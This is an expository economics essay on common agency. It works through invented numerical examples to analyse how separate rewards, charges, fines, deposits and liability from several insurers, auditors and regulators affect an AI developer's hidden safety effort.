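# Whether several auditors, insurers or regulators rewarding one developer's safety effort leads to too little safety

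## One developer and several overseers: the situation and the terms

Economists call it common agency when several parties separately set incentives for the same party. A company that builds AI systems can easily be in this position. Suppose an insurer offers it a lower premium next year if no serious incident occurs this year, an auditor offers to renew a certificate its customers value, and a regulator offers to inspect it less often. All three want the developer to do more safety work, but none can see how much it does, and each decides what to offer without consulting the others. Whether the separate offers lead to too little safety work depends on how large they are, what the overseers can do to a developer whose system fails, and what "too little" means.

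Economists call the party that makes the decision the agent and the parties trying to influence it the principals. Here the agent is the developer and the principals are its overseers, meaning any auditors, insurers, regulators or customer bodies that want the developer to be safer. An overseer's stake is what a safe outcome is worth to it. An insurer's stake is mostly the claims it would otherwise pay. A regulator's is the harm to the public that it exists to prevent, and an auditor's is largely its reputation, which suffers when a system it has certified causes an accident.

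### Payments and charges

A payment is anything of value that the developer receives when results are good, and much of what overseers can offer is not money. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists an insurer's tools as lower premiums for safer practice, safety standards as a condition of cover, audits or direct monitoring, and refusal to pay claims when the policyholder has broken the terms. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that already sells a similar kind of insurance. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC bases both the price and the availability of its cover on the results of its own audits. The company compares this to car insurance, where airbags and anti-lock brakes earn the owner a better rate (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first firm to obtain such a policy,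 according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The certification behind the policy involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

A discount of this sort rewards a good test score, whereas a no-claims discount rewards a year without incidents. Both reward results, and the same economics applies. AIUC is both auditor and insurer, so a single organisation sets those two rewards. Common agency begins when another party, such as a regulator or a large customer, adds its own reward without consulting AIUC.

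A certificate works as a reward when it has legal value. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813, as the law firm Pillsbury summarised it, would have given a developer holding a private body's certificate an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence is a ground on which a defendant can escape liability even if the claimant's facts are right. The governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The California State Senate describes the new law as a voluntary framework, in effect from January, for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly defines such an organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise.

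Customers reward a developer with a better safety record by buying from it. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes an indirect version, in which AI vendors need insurance to win contracts from large firms and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. A regulator can reward the developer with lighter inspections, which save staff time and disruption. A bounty pays the developer for each flaw it finds and reports. Grants count as rewards only if they depend on results. An unconditional grant may make safety work affordable, but it gives the developer no reason to care how the work turns out.

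A charge is something the developer loses when results are bad, such as a fine, damages owed to victims, or a deposit it forfeits after an incident.

Missing a million-dollar bonus and paying a million-dollar fine give a developer the same incentive, because its effort depends on the gap between the payoffs from a good result and a bad one. But the bonus costs the overseers a million dollars in every safe year, while the fine costs them nothing. The two can be distinguished by comparing the developer's position after a bad result with where it would have stood had it never dealt with the overseer. If it is worse off, the overseer imposed a charge; otherwise, the overseer offered a payment that fell to zero. Losing a discount on insurance that the developer could have done without is therefore a lost payment, while a surcharge on legally compulsory insurance is a charge. Trout's refused claim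 is close to the boundary between the two, since the developer would have borne the loss anyway and is worse off only by the premium.

A non-negative payment is a reward that can fall to zero but never become a charge, and there are good reasons to think that many overseers can offer nothing else. In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2022) study lobby groups that each promise to pay a policymaker if a reform passes. The developer's situation has the same structure, with "no serious incident" in place of "the reform passes". They argue that a policymaker would renege if a disappointed group asked for compensation, so only deals with non-negative payments are enforceable. A regulator with the power to fine is in a stronger position than a lobby group, but Trout points out that a large enough catastrophe would leave an AI company insolvent and unable to pay the damages it owed, which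 limits how much anyone can charge it.

### Hidden effort and noisy results

Safety work is hidden effort when overseers can neither observe it nor write it into a contract. An overseer can fairly easily check whether a developer employs people to attack its own systems, and perhaps how many, but it is much harder to check whether the developer acted on the most serious problems they found.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) illustrates the problem with an example in which several levels of government tax the same firm and want it to cut its effluent, but cannot see what happens inside the plant. In *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (Mastrolia and Ren, 2018), several owners grow different crops in one field and hire the same beekeeper to pollinate them. Each owner has to motivate him without seeing what he and his bees do for her crop.

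How much of the developer's safety effort overseers can observe will vary. Trout reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires and now scan their policyholders' defences continuously. He adds that a live AI system is cheap to stress-test compared with a nuclear power plant, but warns that the information gap between insurers and developers could remain large because AI changes so fast.

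The overseers do see the result, but it is a noisy sign of effort. A careful developer can still have an accident, and a year without one doesn't show that the developer was careful. Lefebvre and Martimort assume in their model that every outcome remains possible whatever the agent does. They conclude that even a well-meaning court could not establish, at least from a single episode, that the agent had fallen short.

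The noise is severe for serious incidents because they are rare. Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the frequency of serious reactor incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years. The following calculation, which is not Trout's, uses that figure only as an illustration and does not estimate AI risk. A careful developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 400 would have about a 97.5 percent chance of going ten years without a serious incident. A careless developer with twice the risk would have about a 95 percent chance. An overseer who sees ten years without a serious incident therefore learns almost nothing about whether the developer is careful or careless.

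The overseers can still influence effort by rewarding results, since effort shifts the odds, but the reward may have to be very large. In the same example, care raises the chance of a safe year by a quarter of a percentage point. If care costs the developer $1 million a year, the reward for a safe year has to reach $400 million before care pays for itself. Effort affects test scores and near-misses more than it affects disasters, so overseers have a reason to reward good scores and fewer near-misses where they can, provided the scores track the danger.

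All this assumes that the overseers cannot see the developer's effort but do know the odds. The second assumption is generous for AI. Transformer's article points out that insurers still have no sophisticated risk models for the most advanced systems, and that an insurer that cannot model the risk cannot reward care accurately. Not knowing the odds would remain a problem even if the overseers could see the developer's effort.

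### A safe outcome as a public good

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Street lighting is the usual example. For overseers, a year without a serious incident has both properties. The insurer has no large claim to pay, the regulator has no disaster to answer for, and the auditor's certificate keeps its value, no matter whose reward led the developer to take care. The beekeeper's work differs in this respect, because a hive can't be in two owners' crops at once.

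When all the lobby groups favour the reform, Lefebvre and Martimort likewise describe the policymaker's effort as a public good, to which each group contributes by adding its own reward. Each overseer also benefits from the rewards that the others offer, which gives it a reason to free-ride by offering less, so separate rewards can fall short.

Trout also writes about public goods and free-riding, but mostly about free-riding among developers. Each AI company pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors get much of the benefit, and each would suffer if another company caused the industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident. Because that problem can arise without any overseers, and free-riding among overseers can arise with only one developer, a solution to one may not help with the other.

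The public-good description also holds only to the extent that the overseers want the same thing. If one cares about leaked data and another about dangerous chemistry, work on the first may take effort away from the second, and the developer's situation is then more like the beekeeper's.

### Two yardsticks

"Too little" safety effort means nothing until one says less than what. Economists use two benchmarks, and they can be far apart.

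The full-information level is the effort that would be best for the parties as a group if everyone could see the developer's effort and a contract could specify it. At that level, the last hour of effort costs the developer as much as it is worth to all the overseers combined. Economists call this the first best. It maximises total benefit minus cost for the parties in the model only, so if no overseer represents some of the people an incident would hurt, it is too low for society as a whole.

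The joint level is the safety effort the developer chooses when the overseers set one reward together, with the same limited information and the same rules about payments and charges as before. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston treat the group as a single principal and call the result the cooperative outcome.

When overseers can reward but not charge, the joint level is lower than the full-information level. The $400 million example suggests why. To get more effort, the overseers must raise the reward for a safe year, and they then pay the higher reward in every safe year, including those that would have been safe anyway. The developer ends up with far more than its effort cost it, and the excess is the developer's rent. The rent is not a loss to the overseers and developer combined, because it only transfers money between them. But the overseers pay it, so even when they act together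 they settle for less effort than the full-information level.

The size of the shortfall, and how much of it merging the overseers could fix, depends on the level used for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full-information level is 60 hours of safety work a week, the joint level is 30, and the developer actually does 20. The developer is then 40 hours short of the full-information level, but only 10 of those hours are missing because the overseers act separately. Merging or coordinating the overseers would recover those 10. Recovering the other 30 would require making the effort easier to see or finding a way to charge the developer when things go wrong. If the developer were already doing 30 hours, half the worthwhile safety work would still be missing, but merging the overseers would not add any.

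### Where the idea comes from

Bernheim and Whinston note in *Common Agency* that the first models of common agency were few and that each dealt with one specialised problem. Braverman and Stiglitz wrote in 1982 about sharecroppers who answer to landlords and creditors at the same time. Another early model, in Baron's *Noncooperative Regulation of a Nonlocalized Externality* (1985), concerned acid rain, where cleaner power stations cost consumers in the American Midwest money and benefit people in the Northeast. In this model, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates a monopolist's pollution while a public utilities commission regulates its price, and the firm hides information about how well its options for cutting pollution work. Baron compares what happens when the two regulators act separately with what happens when they cooperate.

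The general theory followed in two papers the next year. In February, Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, considered bidders who each offer a decision-maker a menu of payments, one for each possible action. Everyone can see which action he takes, and no bid can fall below a floor, which they set at zero. They proved that if every bid reflects how much the bidder really prefers one action to another, the decision-maker picks the action that is best for the whole group. Free-riding is therefore not inevitable, even though the problem closely resembles a choice among public projects, where one would expect people to free-ride on each other's contributions. There are also bad equilibria, in which bidders don't make serious offers for the better alternatives because the others don't either.

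*Common Agency*, published in July, instead assumes that the principals see the outcome but not the action, and it lets them either reward or charge the agent. Lefebvre and Martimort's model combines elements of both papers, with effort that nobody can verify and payments that cannot be negative. This makes it the closest of these models to a developer whom several overseers can reward but none can charge.

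### All the offers or some of them

Bernheim and Whinston also introduced the distinction between "delegated" and "intrinsic" common agency, though the terms have since changed meaning. In *Common Agency*, agency is delegated when several parties voluntarily hand a decision to one agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. It is intrinsic when the decision naturally belongs to the agent and others try to influence it, as when several government bodies regulate one firm. By that definition, the AI developer is always an intrinsic agent, because the decision about its safety effort was its own from the start.

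Later work distinguishes intrinsic from delegated agency by what the agent may refuse. *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2003) defines an intrinsic agent as one that must accept all the contracts or none, and a delegated agent as one that may also accept some and refuse the rest. This definition is more useful for a developer. A company that wants to operate in a country must accept all of that country's regulators or stay out. It can turn down an insurer or a private auditor and keep the others, and California's verification scheme is also voluntary. Most developers probably face a mixture of overseers they can refuse and overseers they can't.

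Even when overseers can only reward, it matters whether the developer must accept all their offers or none, or can choose among them. The developer has no reason to refuse an offer that can never cost it anything, and Lefebvre and Martimort prove that assuming it accepts every such offer changes nothing. The two cases differ in which payments must not fall below zero. A developer that must take everything or nothing cares only about the total, so Lefebvre and Martimort apply the limit only to the total, and one overseer may take back part of what another has promised. When the developer can choose, they apply the limit to each overseer's payment separately. An overseer who thinks the others are paying for too much effort can then stop contributing, but it cannot undo what they pay.

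## How much several overseers pay in total, and which of them pay nothing

How much the overseers pay, and whether all of them pay, follow from Lefebvre and Martimort's model of lobby groups that pay a policy-maker if a reform passes. The mathematics also applies outside politics, provided that outsiders cannot see effort, the result is either good or bad, payments cannot fall below zero, and all the payers prefer the good result. A developer whose overseers can reward it but not charge it meets these conditions at least roughly, and one can work out what changes where the fit is poor.

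The developer's effort e equals the probability of a safe outcome, so e = 0.3 means a safe outcome is 30 percent likely. That effort costs the developer ψ(e). The marginal cost of safety is ψ′(e), which rises with effort at the rate ψ″(e). Overseer i has a stake Sᵢ and pays tᵢ if the outcome is safe. It pays nothing after a bad outcome, because paying then would only weaken the developer's incentive. S is the sum of the stakes, and T is the sum of the payments.

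The overseers simultaneously announce what each will pay if the outcome is safe. The developer then accepts the offers it wants and chooses its effort. An equilibrium is a set of payments at which no overseer could do better by changing its own payment while the others kept theirs the same.

This section uses one invented example throughout. The cost of effort is ψ(e) = e²/(2μ) with μ = 0.9, so ψ′(e) = e/0.9 and ψ″(e) = 1/0.9. A larger μ would make safety cheaper. The stakes add up to 1, which could stand for $100 million. Lefebvre and Martimort use the same cost function in their own examples, but the numbers and arithmetic here are not theirs.

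### What one joint reward would buy

At the full-information level, a little more safety costs the developer exactly what it is worth to all the overseers together:

S = ψ′(e)

In the example, 1 = e/0.9, so e = 0.90.

When effort is hidden, the overseers can influence it only through the reward. A developer that will receive T after a safe outcome expects a net gain of eT − ψ(e), so it chooses the effort at which T = ψ′(e). The reward needed for any level of effort is therefore the slope of the cost curve at that level. To get effort of 0.90 in the example, the overseers would have to offer T = 1, the full value of a safe outcome to them, which would leave them with nothing.

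Acting together, they would rather choose the effort that maximises what they keep, e(S − T). A slightly higher e gives them S − T more often. But to get it they must raise the reward at the rate ψ″(e), and they pay the higher reward in all the cases that turn out safe, which is a fraction e of the total. They stop where S − T = eψ″(e). Since T = ψ′(e), the joint level satisfies:

S = ψ′(e) + eψ″(e)

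The added term, eψ″(e), is the marginal rent, the rate at which the developer's rent grows as the overseers ask for more effort. In the example, the joint effort level is 0.45, half the full-information level, and the reward is 0.50. The developer's expected payment is 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 and its effort costs it 0.1125, so half of the expected payment is rent.

### Why separate rewards buy less

Suppose two overseers have stakes of 0.5 each, and each starts by paying half the joint reward, 0.25. Each then nets 0.45 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.1125. If one cuts its payment to 0.125, effort falls to 0.3375, but that overseer keeps 0.375 whenever the outcome is safe, so it nets about 0.127. The other nets only about 0.084. It has the same reason to cut, and the payments settle only when each has fallen to one-sixth. Effort is then 0.30 and each overseer nets 0.10, less than the 0.1125 it netted at the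 start.

The general condition takes one more step. An overseer acting alone nets e(Sᵢ − tᵢ). If it wants a little more effort, the total reward has to rise by just as much as before, and because the others' payments stay where they are, the whole increase comes out of its own pocket. In return it receives only its own Sᵢ − tᵢ more often. It stops where:

Sᵢ − tᵢ = eψ″(e)

Each overseer therefore holds back from its payment an amount equal to the entire marginal rent. When the overseers act jointly, they hold it back once. If there are n of them and all pay, adding up their conditions gives S − T = n·eψ″(e), or:

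S = ψ′(e) + n·eψ″(e)

Lefebvre and Martimort call this an n-fold distortion, because each overseer weighs the full cost of a larger rent against only a fraction of the benefit. They also show that the rent causes the distortion. If overseers could charge the developer as well as pay it, they could take the rent back, and even separate offers would produce the full-information level of safety effort.

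In the running example the condition becomes e = μS/(n + 1), so effort is the full-information level divided by n + 1.

| Who sets the reward | Effort | Total reward | Developer's rent | Overseers' net gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.90 | – | – | – | 0.45 |
| All overseers jointly | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.1125 | 0.225 | 0.3375 |
| Two equal overseers, separately | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
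| Five equal overseers, separately | 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 0.1375 |

Total surplus is the value of the safe outcomes minus the cost of the effort. It falls by 0.0875 when two overseers replace a joint reward with separate ones. The developer loses 0.0625 of this because, although it does less work, it also collects much less rent. The overseers lose only 0.025 between them. A developer might therefore gain more than its overseers if the overseers coordinated, contrary to the usual picture of a firm playing its regulators off against each other.

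The 1/(n + 1) formula is specific to this cost curve. If the cost were e³/(3μ), which stays low for longer and then climbs more steeply, five equal overseers would get about 52 percent of the joint level, compared with a third in the running example. Separate rewards still fall short of a joint one, but nobody knows the shape of a real developer's cost curve well enough to estimate the shortfall.

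Lefebvre and Martimort prove that the equilibrium is unique. As effort rises, the overseers are willing to pay less in total while the developer needs more, so only one level of effort can satisfy both. The result therefore does not depend on bad luck or mistrust, and each overseer would choose the same payment even if it knew exactly what the others were going to do.

### More overseers, or more at stake

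The total stake in the table is always 1, so five overseers have a fifth each. The table therefore doesn't show that every additional overseer makes a developer less safe. It shows roughly what happens when the same stake is split among more owners, as when a government divides one agency's responsibilities between two, or two insurers share a policy that one used to carry. Effort then falls, and Lefebvre and Martimort show that it approaches zero as the number of owners grows without limit.

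A new overseer may instead bring a stake that nobody was acting on before, as when a second country starts to regulate a developer whose systems its citizens use. In this case effort cannot fall. If it did, the marginal rent would be smaller, so the existing overseers would hold back less and pay more. Their larger payments, plus anything the newcomer added, would give the developer a bigger reward than before. It would then work harder, which contradicts the assumption that effort fell.

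The table below compares the two cases. In the last two columns, every overseer brings a new stake of 0.2.

| Number of equal overseers | Total stake fixed at 1: separate | Total stake fixed at 1: joint | New stake of 0.2 each: separate | New stake of 0.2 each: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

When each new overseer brings a new stake, separate effort rises from 0.09 with one overseer to 0.15 with five. The early overseers take advantage of the later ones by paying less, but they cut their payments by less than the newcomers add. Each overseer pays 0.067 when there are two, and half that when there are five. The gap between separate effort and the joint level grows quickly, from zero with one overseer to 0.30 with five. In this example, separate effort would never exceed 0.18, however many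 more overseers arrived.

So whether a developer has too many overseers depends on the alternative. Five overseers acting separately do better than any one of them would alone, but much worse than they would with a joint reward. Abolishing four of them helps only if the remaining one takes over the others' stakes. If it still cares only about its own fifth of the stakes, effort drops from 0.15 to 0.09.

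### Overseers who pay nothing

Real stakes will differ a great deal. The condition above says that every paying overseer holds back the same amount, eψ″(e), regardless of how large its stake is. An overseer whose stake is smaller than that would have to make a negative payment, which the rules exclude, so it pays nothing. In general:

tᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ − eψ″(e))

If three overseers have stakes of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, only the first two pay. If the overseer with the largest stake paid alone, effort would be 0.2475 and the marginal rent would be 0.275. The second overseer's stake of 0.35 is higher than that rent, so it pays too, which raises effort to 0.27 and the marginal rent to 0.30. The third overseer's stake of 0.10 is below 0.30, so it pays nothing. The payments are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.

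The third overseer would like the developer to be safer, but it pays nothing because of what an extra unit of effort would cost it. To get any more effort, it would have to top up the reward in every safe outcome, including those the other two had already paid for.

The overseer with 0.35 at stake pays a fifth as much as the one with 0.55. Both hold back 0.30, so they have the same net gain, 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.081. The largest overseer gains nothing from having more at stake than the others, because it pays the whole difference to the developer. Lefebvre and Martimort connect this pattern to the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote in 1965 of the exploitation of the great by the small.

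They also work out when small overseers pay nothing, in a case with two kinds of overseer. With their quadratic cost function, a small overseer pays only if its stake is at least n₂/(n₂ + 1) of a large one's, where n₂ is the number of large overseers. If there is one large overseer, a small one needs at least half as much at stake, and if there are four, at least 80 percent. The number of small overseers doesn't affect this threshold. For example, if a regulator has a stake of 0.4 and six customers have 0.1 each, none of the customers pays, even though together they have more at stake than the regulator. Effort is then 0.18, whereas a joint reward would have raised it to 0.45.

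Drop-out accounts for part of the shortfall from the joint level, but having more overseers pay does not necessarily increase effort. If the three stakes in the earlier example were equal, all three overseers would pay, and effort would be 0.225, less than the 0.27 when the stakes are unequal and only two pay. Lefebvre and Martimort give a starker case, in which one group has the whole stake and another has none. Dividing the stake equally leads the second group to pay too, and reduces effort by a third. With the quadratic cost function, effort depends only on the paying overseers' combined stake, which raises it, and their number, which lowers it. Moving 0.10 from the largest overseer to the second would not change effort, since both would still pay and their combined stake would be the same. If the largest overseer instead took over the 0.10 stake of the overseer that pays nothing, effort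 would rise from 0.27 to 0.30.

All this assumes that the developer can accept some offers and reject others, so no single payment can be negative. If it must accept all or none, only the total payment is limited, and the small overseer can take money from the developer instead of paying nothing. In the three-overseer example, it would take back 0.15 of the 0.40 that the other two then pay, because at the margin it values the money more than the extra safety, and effort would fall to 0.225. A tax on the bonuses that other overseers pay would work like this. Without the third overseer, the other two would have bought effort of 0.27, so this case is an exception to the rule that a new overseer with a new stake never lowers effort.

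The model also assumes that a payment costs the overseer what it is worth to the developer. This is right for cash and most insurance discounts, but doubtful for certificates and lighter inspection. A certificate may cost an auditor little to renew even when the developer would lose important customers without it, and lighter inspection may even save the regulator money. Lefebvre and Martimort don't consider such rewards, but their method extends to them easily. An overseer that can provide a dollar's worth of reward for 25 cents behaves as if its stake were four times as large. If the third overseer in the example has this advantage, its stake of 0.10 counts as 0.40. It now supplies a reward worth 0.075 to the developer, and effort rises from 0.27 to about 0.29. Overseers are therefore most likely to drop out when they have little at stake and can offer only money.

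### The developer's own interest in safety

A developer would normally want a safe outcome even if nobody rewarded it, because a serious incident could cost it customers, staff and reputation. Lefebvre and Martimort allow for this by giving the policy-maker a preference of his own about the reform. Call the developer's own stake S₀. It adds to the payments:

S₀ + T = ψ′(e)

In the earlier example, overseers with stakes of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 paid 0.30 in total for an effort of 0.27. If the developer also has a stake of 0.10, effort rises to 0.30, but the overseers' payments fall to about 0.233. The largest overseer now pays 0.217 and the second only 0.017. Two-thirds of the developer's stake goes to reducing the overseers' payments and one-third to increasing safety.

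The reason is again the marginal rent. A developer that is already working harder produces safe outcomes more often, and any increase in the reward is payable in all of them. This makes extra effort more expensive to buy, so each paying overseer holds back more. With the quadratic cost function and k overseers paying, the developer's stake S₀ reduces their total payment by k/(k + 1) of S₀. One overseer would cut its payment by half of S₀, and nine would together cut theirs by nine-tenths of S₀.

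Displacement can also make overseers stop paying altogether. When the developer's stake reaches 0.15, the second overseer stops paying. Only one payer then remains, and effort rises by half of any further increase in the developer's stake. With this cost function, an overseer with less at stake than the developer never pays.

Lefebvre and Martimort sum up the effect as more effort together with more drop-out. For AI, this means that a lack of outside rewards is hard to interpret. An overseer that offers a developer nothing for its safety record may think the developer is already careful enough, have too little at stake to bother, or expect others to pay. These explanations have quite different implications for how safe the developer is.

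A stronger interest of its own in safety doesn't bring the developer closer to the joint level either. With S₀ at 0.10, effort rises from 0.27 to 0.30 under separate rewards, and from 0.45 to 0.495 under a joint reward. The developer is safer than before, but the loss from acting separately is larger.

### If the parties meet again

The parties in the model interact only once. Real overseers and developers deal with each other for years, and this repetition could remove much of the shortfall.

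Suppose the two equal overseers agree to pay 0.25 each every year, which adds up to the joint reward. If either pays less, both go back to paying one-sixth for good. An overseer that cheats gains about 0.014 that year and loses 0.0125 in every later year. The agreement holds as long as each overseer values next year's gains at more than about 53 percent of this year's. With five overseers, the threshold is about 57 percent. Most insurers and regulators presumably value next year's gains more highly than that.

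This calculation, which is not Lefebvre and Martimort's, requires each overseer to see what the others pay. Lefebvre and Martimort point out that lobbying groups keep the details of their arrangements private, and an insurer may be just as unwilling to publish the discount it gives a particular developer. The overseers can't infer a cut from the results either, because a bad outcome might just be bad luck. So the one-off model seems a better guide where the terms of the rewards are secret than where they are public.

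Repetition also means that the developer would lose its future rent if its overseers stopped dealing with it after an incident. That threat works somewhat like a charge, but it is weaker when the overseers act separately, because the rent is smaller. In the example, the rent is 0.05 a year with two equal overseers acting separately and 0.1125 under a joint reward.

Mastrolia and Ren model common agency in continuous time, with an agent working for several principals over a whole period. They too compare the case where two principals do not cooperate with the case where the two make a single combined offer.

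### Luck, and results in between

In the lobbying model, the reform never passes unless somebody works for it, but an AI system might well go a year without a serious incident even if its developer did very little safety work. Adding this possibility to the model makes separate rewards look considerably worse.

Suppose the outcome is safe 10 percent of the time by luck alone, and effort adds to that. The overseers now pay out in the lucky cases as well, so even the first small amount of effort is expensive to buy. In the running example, the effort that a joint reward buys falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Two equal overseers acting separately buy about 0.23, and five buy less than 0.07. Ten buy none, because each has 0.10 at stake and would have to give up about 0.11 to start raising effort. Lefebvre and Martimort's result that equal overseers all pay something therefore fails here, although ten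 overseers acting jointly would still buy 0.40.

Ten percent is a mild assumption. If serious incidents are as rare as nuclear insurers once thought, nearly every year is safe regardless of the developer's effort, and separate overseers who reward only the absence of disaster may offer too little to change the developer's behavior. This is less of a problem when overseers reward scores on a demanding test, because a careless developer seldom gets a high score by luck.

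The theory is less settled when there are more than two possible outcomes, as with scores and near-misses. Lefebvre and Martimort write that their results would certainly hold with a richer set of outcomes, though the analysis would be more complex, and they leave that work to others. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) allows for many outcomes. Its principals know only the average result that each level of effort produces, and the limit on charges applies to the total payment, so the agent may pay one principal out of another's money. The proof combines the separate contracts into one total, finds a straight-line payment scheme that supports the agent's action, and divides that scheme among the principals. It leaves open whether there is an equilibrium in which every principal uses such a scheme. The formulas above are therefore only a reasonable guess for overseers who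 reward test scores on a sliding scale.

### When overseers don't know each other's stakes

Lefebvre and Martimort assume that everyone knows everyone else's stake. A regulator probably has only a vague idea of what an incident would cost an insurer, and the insurer may not know how much the regulator would pay to avoid one.

Not knowing the other overseers' stakes may matter less when each overseer sets a separate reward. In the quadratic example, an overseer's best payment is half the difference between its own stake and the total it expects the others to pay. If the overseers' expectations are right on average and all of them pay something, average effort is the same as when they know one another's stakes. The calculation is more complicated when some of them might pay nothing.

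To set a joint reward, overseers have to decide who contributes what, and an overseer that expects to pay in proportion to its stake has an incentive to understate that stake. Lefebvre and Martimort (2019), in *When Olson Meets Dahl*, study two opposed interest groups that each have to organise their members before they can lobby. The groups form efficiently when members' preferences are common knowledge, but members free-ride when their preferences are private. Overseers who tried to act together would still free-ride to some extent, so in practice they may not be able to close the whole gap between the separate and the joint level.

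Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026), in *BROCADE*, model a project with several principals, who privately value its success, and several agents, whose effort nobody can see. Each principal states its value, and the agents are paid only if the project succeeds. The designer wants a scheme under which every principal does best by telling the truth. They show that if the scheme may pay out more than it collects, it can get within a constant factor of a demanding benchmark. If the principals' money has to cover the payments and the rules involve no randomness, then in the worst case, even with two agents, the scheme achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of what would be possible.

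That result is about two or more agents and does not automatically apply to a single developer. The scheme can also exclude a principal from the benefits of success, which is impossible when the benefit is a safe outcome. Shi and colleagues call the general problem, which combines hidden effort and private values, "still largely open" and say there has been little progress on it since Bernheim and Whinston's work in the 1980s.

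### A developer that dislikes risk

Everyone in the main model is risk-neutral, so a certain payment of 1 is as good as an even chance of 2. A small developer that depends on a few large rewards might well prefer the certain payment. In an appendix, Lefebvre and Martimort let the agent dislike risk, replace the two outcomes with a continuous measure of performance equal to effort plus random noise, and drop the ban on charges. The principals still free-ride, but now because of risk. The agent wants compensation for the risk that a results-based reward creates, and each principal weighs the whole additional risk premium against only its own benefit.

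In this version total effort is B/(1 + n·rσ²), where B is the principals' total gain from a unit of performance, r measures the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise. With B = 1 and rσ² = 0.5, again invented numbers, the full-information level is 1. A joint reward produces 0.67, while separate rewards produce 0.50 with two equal overseers and 0.29 with five. Separate rewards lose somewhat less here than in the main example, but the pattern is the same. Lefebvre and Martimort add that economists often use this set-up as a simplified description of a long relationship, which gives some reassurance that free-riding does not depend on the game being played only once.

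Unequal stakes cause more trouble than before. In an example with rσ² = 0.5, one principal gains 1 from a unit of performance and the other gains 5. The principal that gains 1 would like to give the agent a fixed payment regardless of performance, in exchange for paying it less when performance is good. This amounts to selling the agent insurance, which weakens its incentive to work.

The two cannot both do business with the agent in equilibrium, and only the larger one does. But the smaller one's offer remains available, so the larger one must keep its own reward low enough that the agent does not accept both. It pays 2 for each unit of performance, while the same formula implies it would have paid 3.33 on its own. Effort is also 40% lower. With a risk-averse developer, an overseer that pays nothing can therefore reduce safety just by being willing to insure.

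## What changes when overseers can also charge the developer

In the running example, when two equal overseers could only reward the developer, it chose effort of 0.30, a third of the full-information level. Now suppose they can also charge it. Each pays the developer 0.275 after a safe outcome and collects 0.225 after an unsafe one. The developer receives 0.55 in total if the outcome is safe and loses 0.45 if it is unsafe, a difference of 1. It therefore chooses the full-information effort of 0.90, even though the overseers still can't see its effort and don't consult each other.

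Hidden effort alone doesn't cause the shortfall. Lefebvre and Martimort prove that principals who act separately always get the efficient level of effort when the agent is risk-neutral and payments can go in either direction.

### Passing on the whole stake

The same deal can take the form of a fee. Each overseer charges the developer 0.225 whatever happens, and hands over its entire stake of 0.5 if the outcome is safe. The developer therefore gains 0.275 from each overseer after a safe outcome and loses 0.225 after an unsafe one. The overseer ends up with 0.225 either way. Because the developer now holds both overseers' stakes, it weighs the cost of safety against the full benefit.

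An overseer might still be tempted to pass on less than its whole stake and let the other provide the incentive. To see why it doesn't, let dᵢ be the difference that overseer i makes between a safe and an unsafe outcome, and D the difference that the others make. Any gain that the overseer creates for the developer it can collect through the fee, so it wants the effort that maximises their combined gain:

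e(Sᵢ + D) − ψ(e)

This is highest at the effort where Sᵢ + D = ψ′(e), and the developer chooses the effort where dᵢ + D = ψ′(e). Whatever the others offer, these are the same only if dᵢ = Sᵢ. An overseer that can only reward holds back the marginal rent because it can't recover that money, but here it recovers the money through the fee.

The overseers' combined net gain rises from 0.20 to 0.45, and the developer's rent falls from 0.05 to zero. The developer does three times as much safety work but is worse off, so it has good reason to prefer overseers who can only reward it.

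The fees must add up to 0.45, but the theory doesn't determine how the overseers split that total. If the developer can refuse one overseer and keep the other, each fee can lie anywhere between 0.1125 and 0.3375. Neither the split nor a merger of the overseers affects effort, though a merger can at most help them take more of the developer's rent. No overseer drops out because its stake is too small.

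Lefebvre and Martimort add that hidden effort makes the efficient result more secure in one respect. When everyone can see the agent's action, principals can make careless offers for actions they know the agent won't take, and these offers can sustain inefficient equilibria. When effort is hidden and every outcome remains possible, a principal may have to honor any promise it makes. All equilibria are then efficient, so there is no need to assume that the principals settle on a good one.

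### Fines, deposits and liability

Since only the gap between the developer's two results matters, all the legal arrangements in the table produce effort of 0.90.

| Arrangement | Developer's result if safe | Developer's result if unsafe | Expected gain after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards equal to the full stakes | +1 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Bonus and fine | +0.55 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Full liability | 0 | −1 | −0.55 |

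Overseers would never offer the full-stake rewards, because those rewards leave them with nothing. They do best under full liability, but the developer then loses 0.55 on average and stays in business only if it earns at least that much elsewhere. No developer would accept this voluntarily, which is why liability of this kind usually comes from law rather than contract.

The bonus and fine could be set in a private contract, but the developer might refuse to pay the fine after an incident. A deposit avoids this problem because the developer pays each overseer 0.225 at the start of the year and gets 0.5 back from each if the year is safe. The developer must then trust the overseers to pay, since each owes it more than twice its deposit after a safe year.

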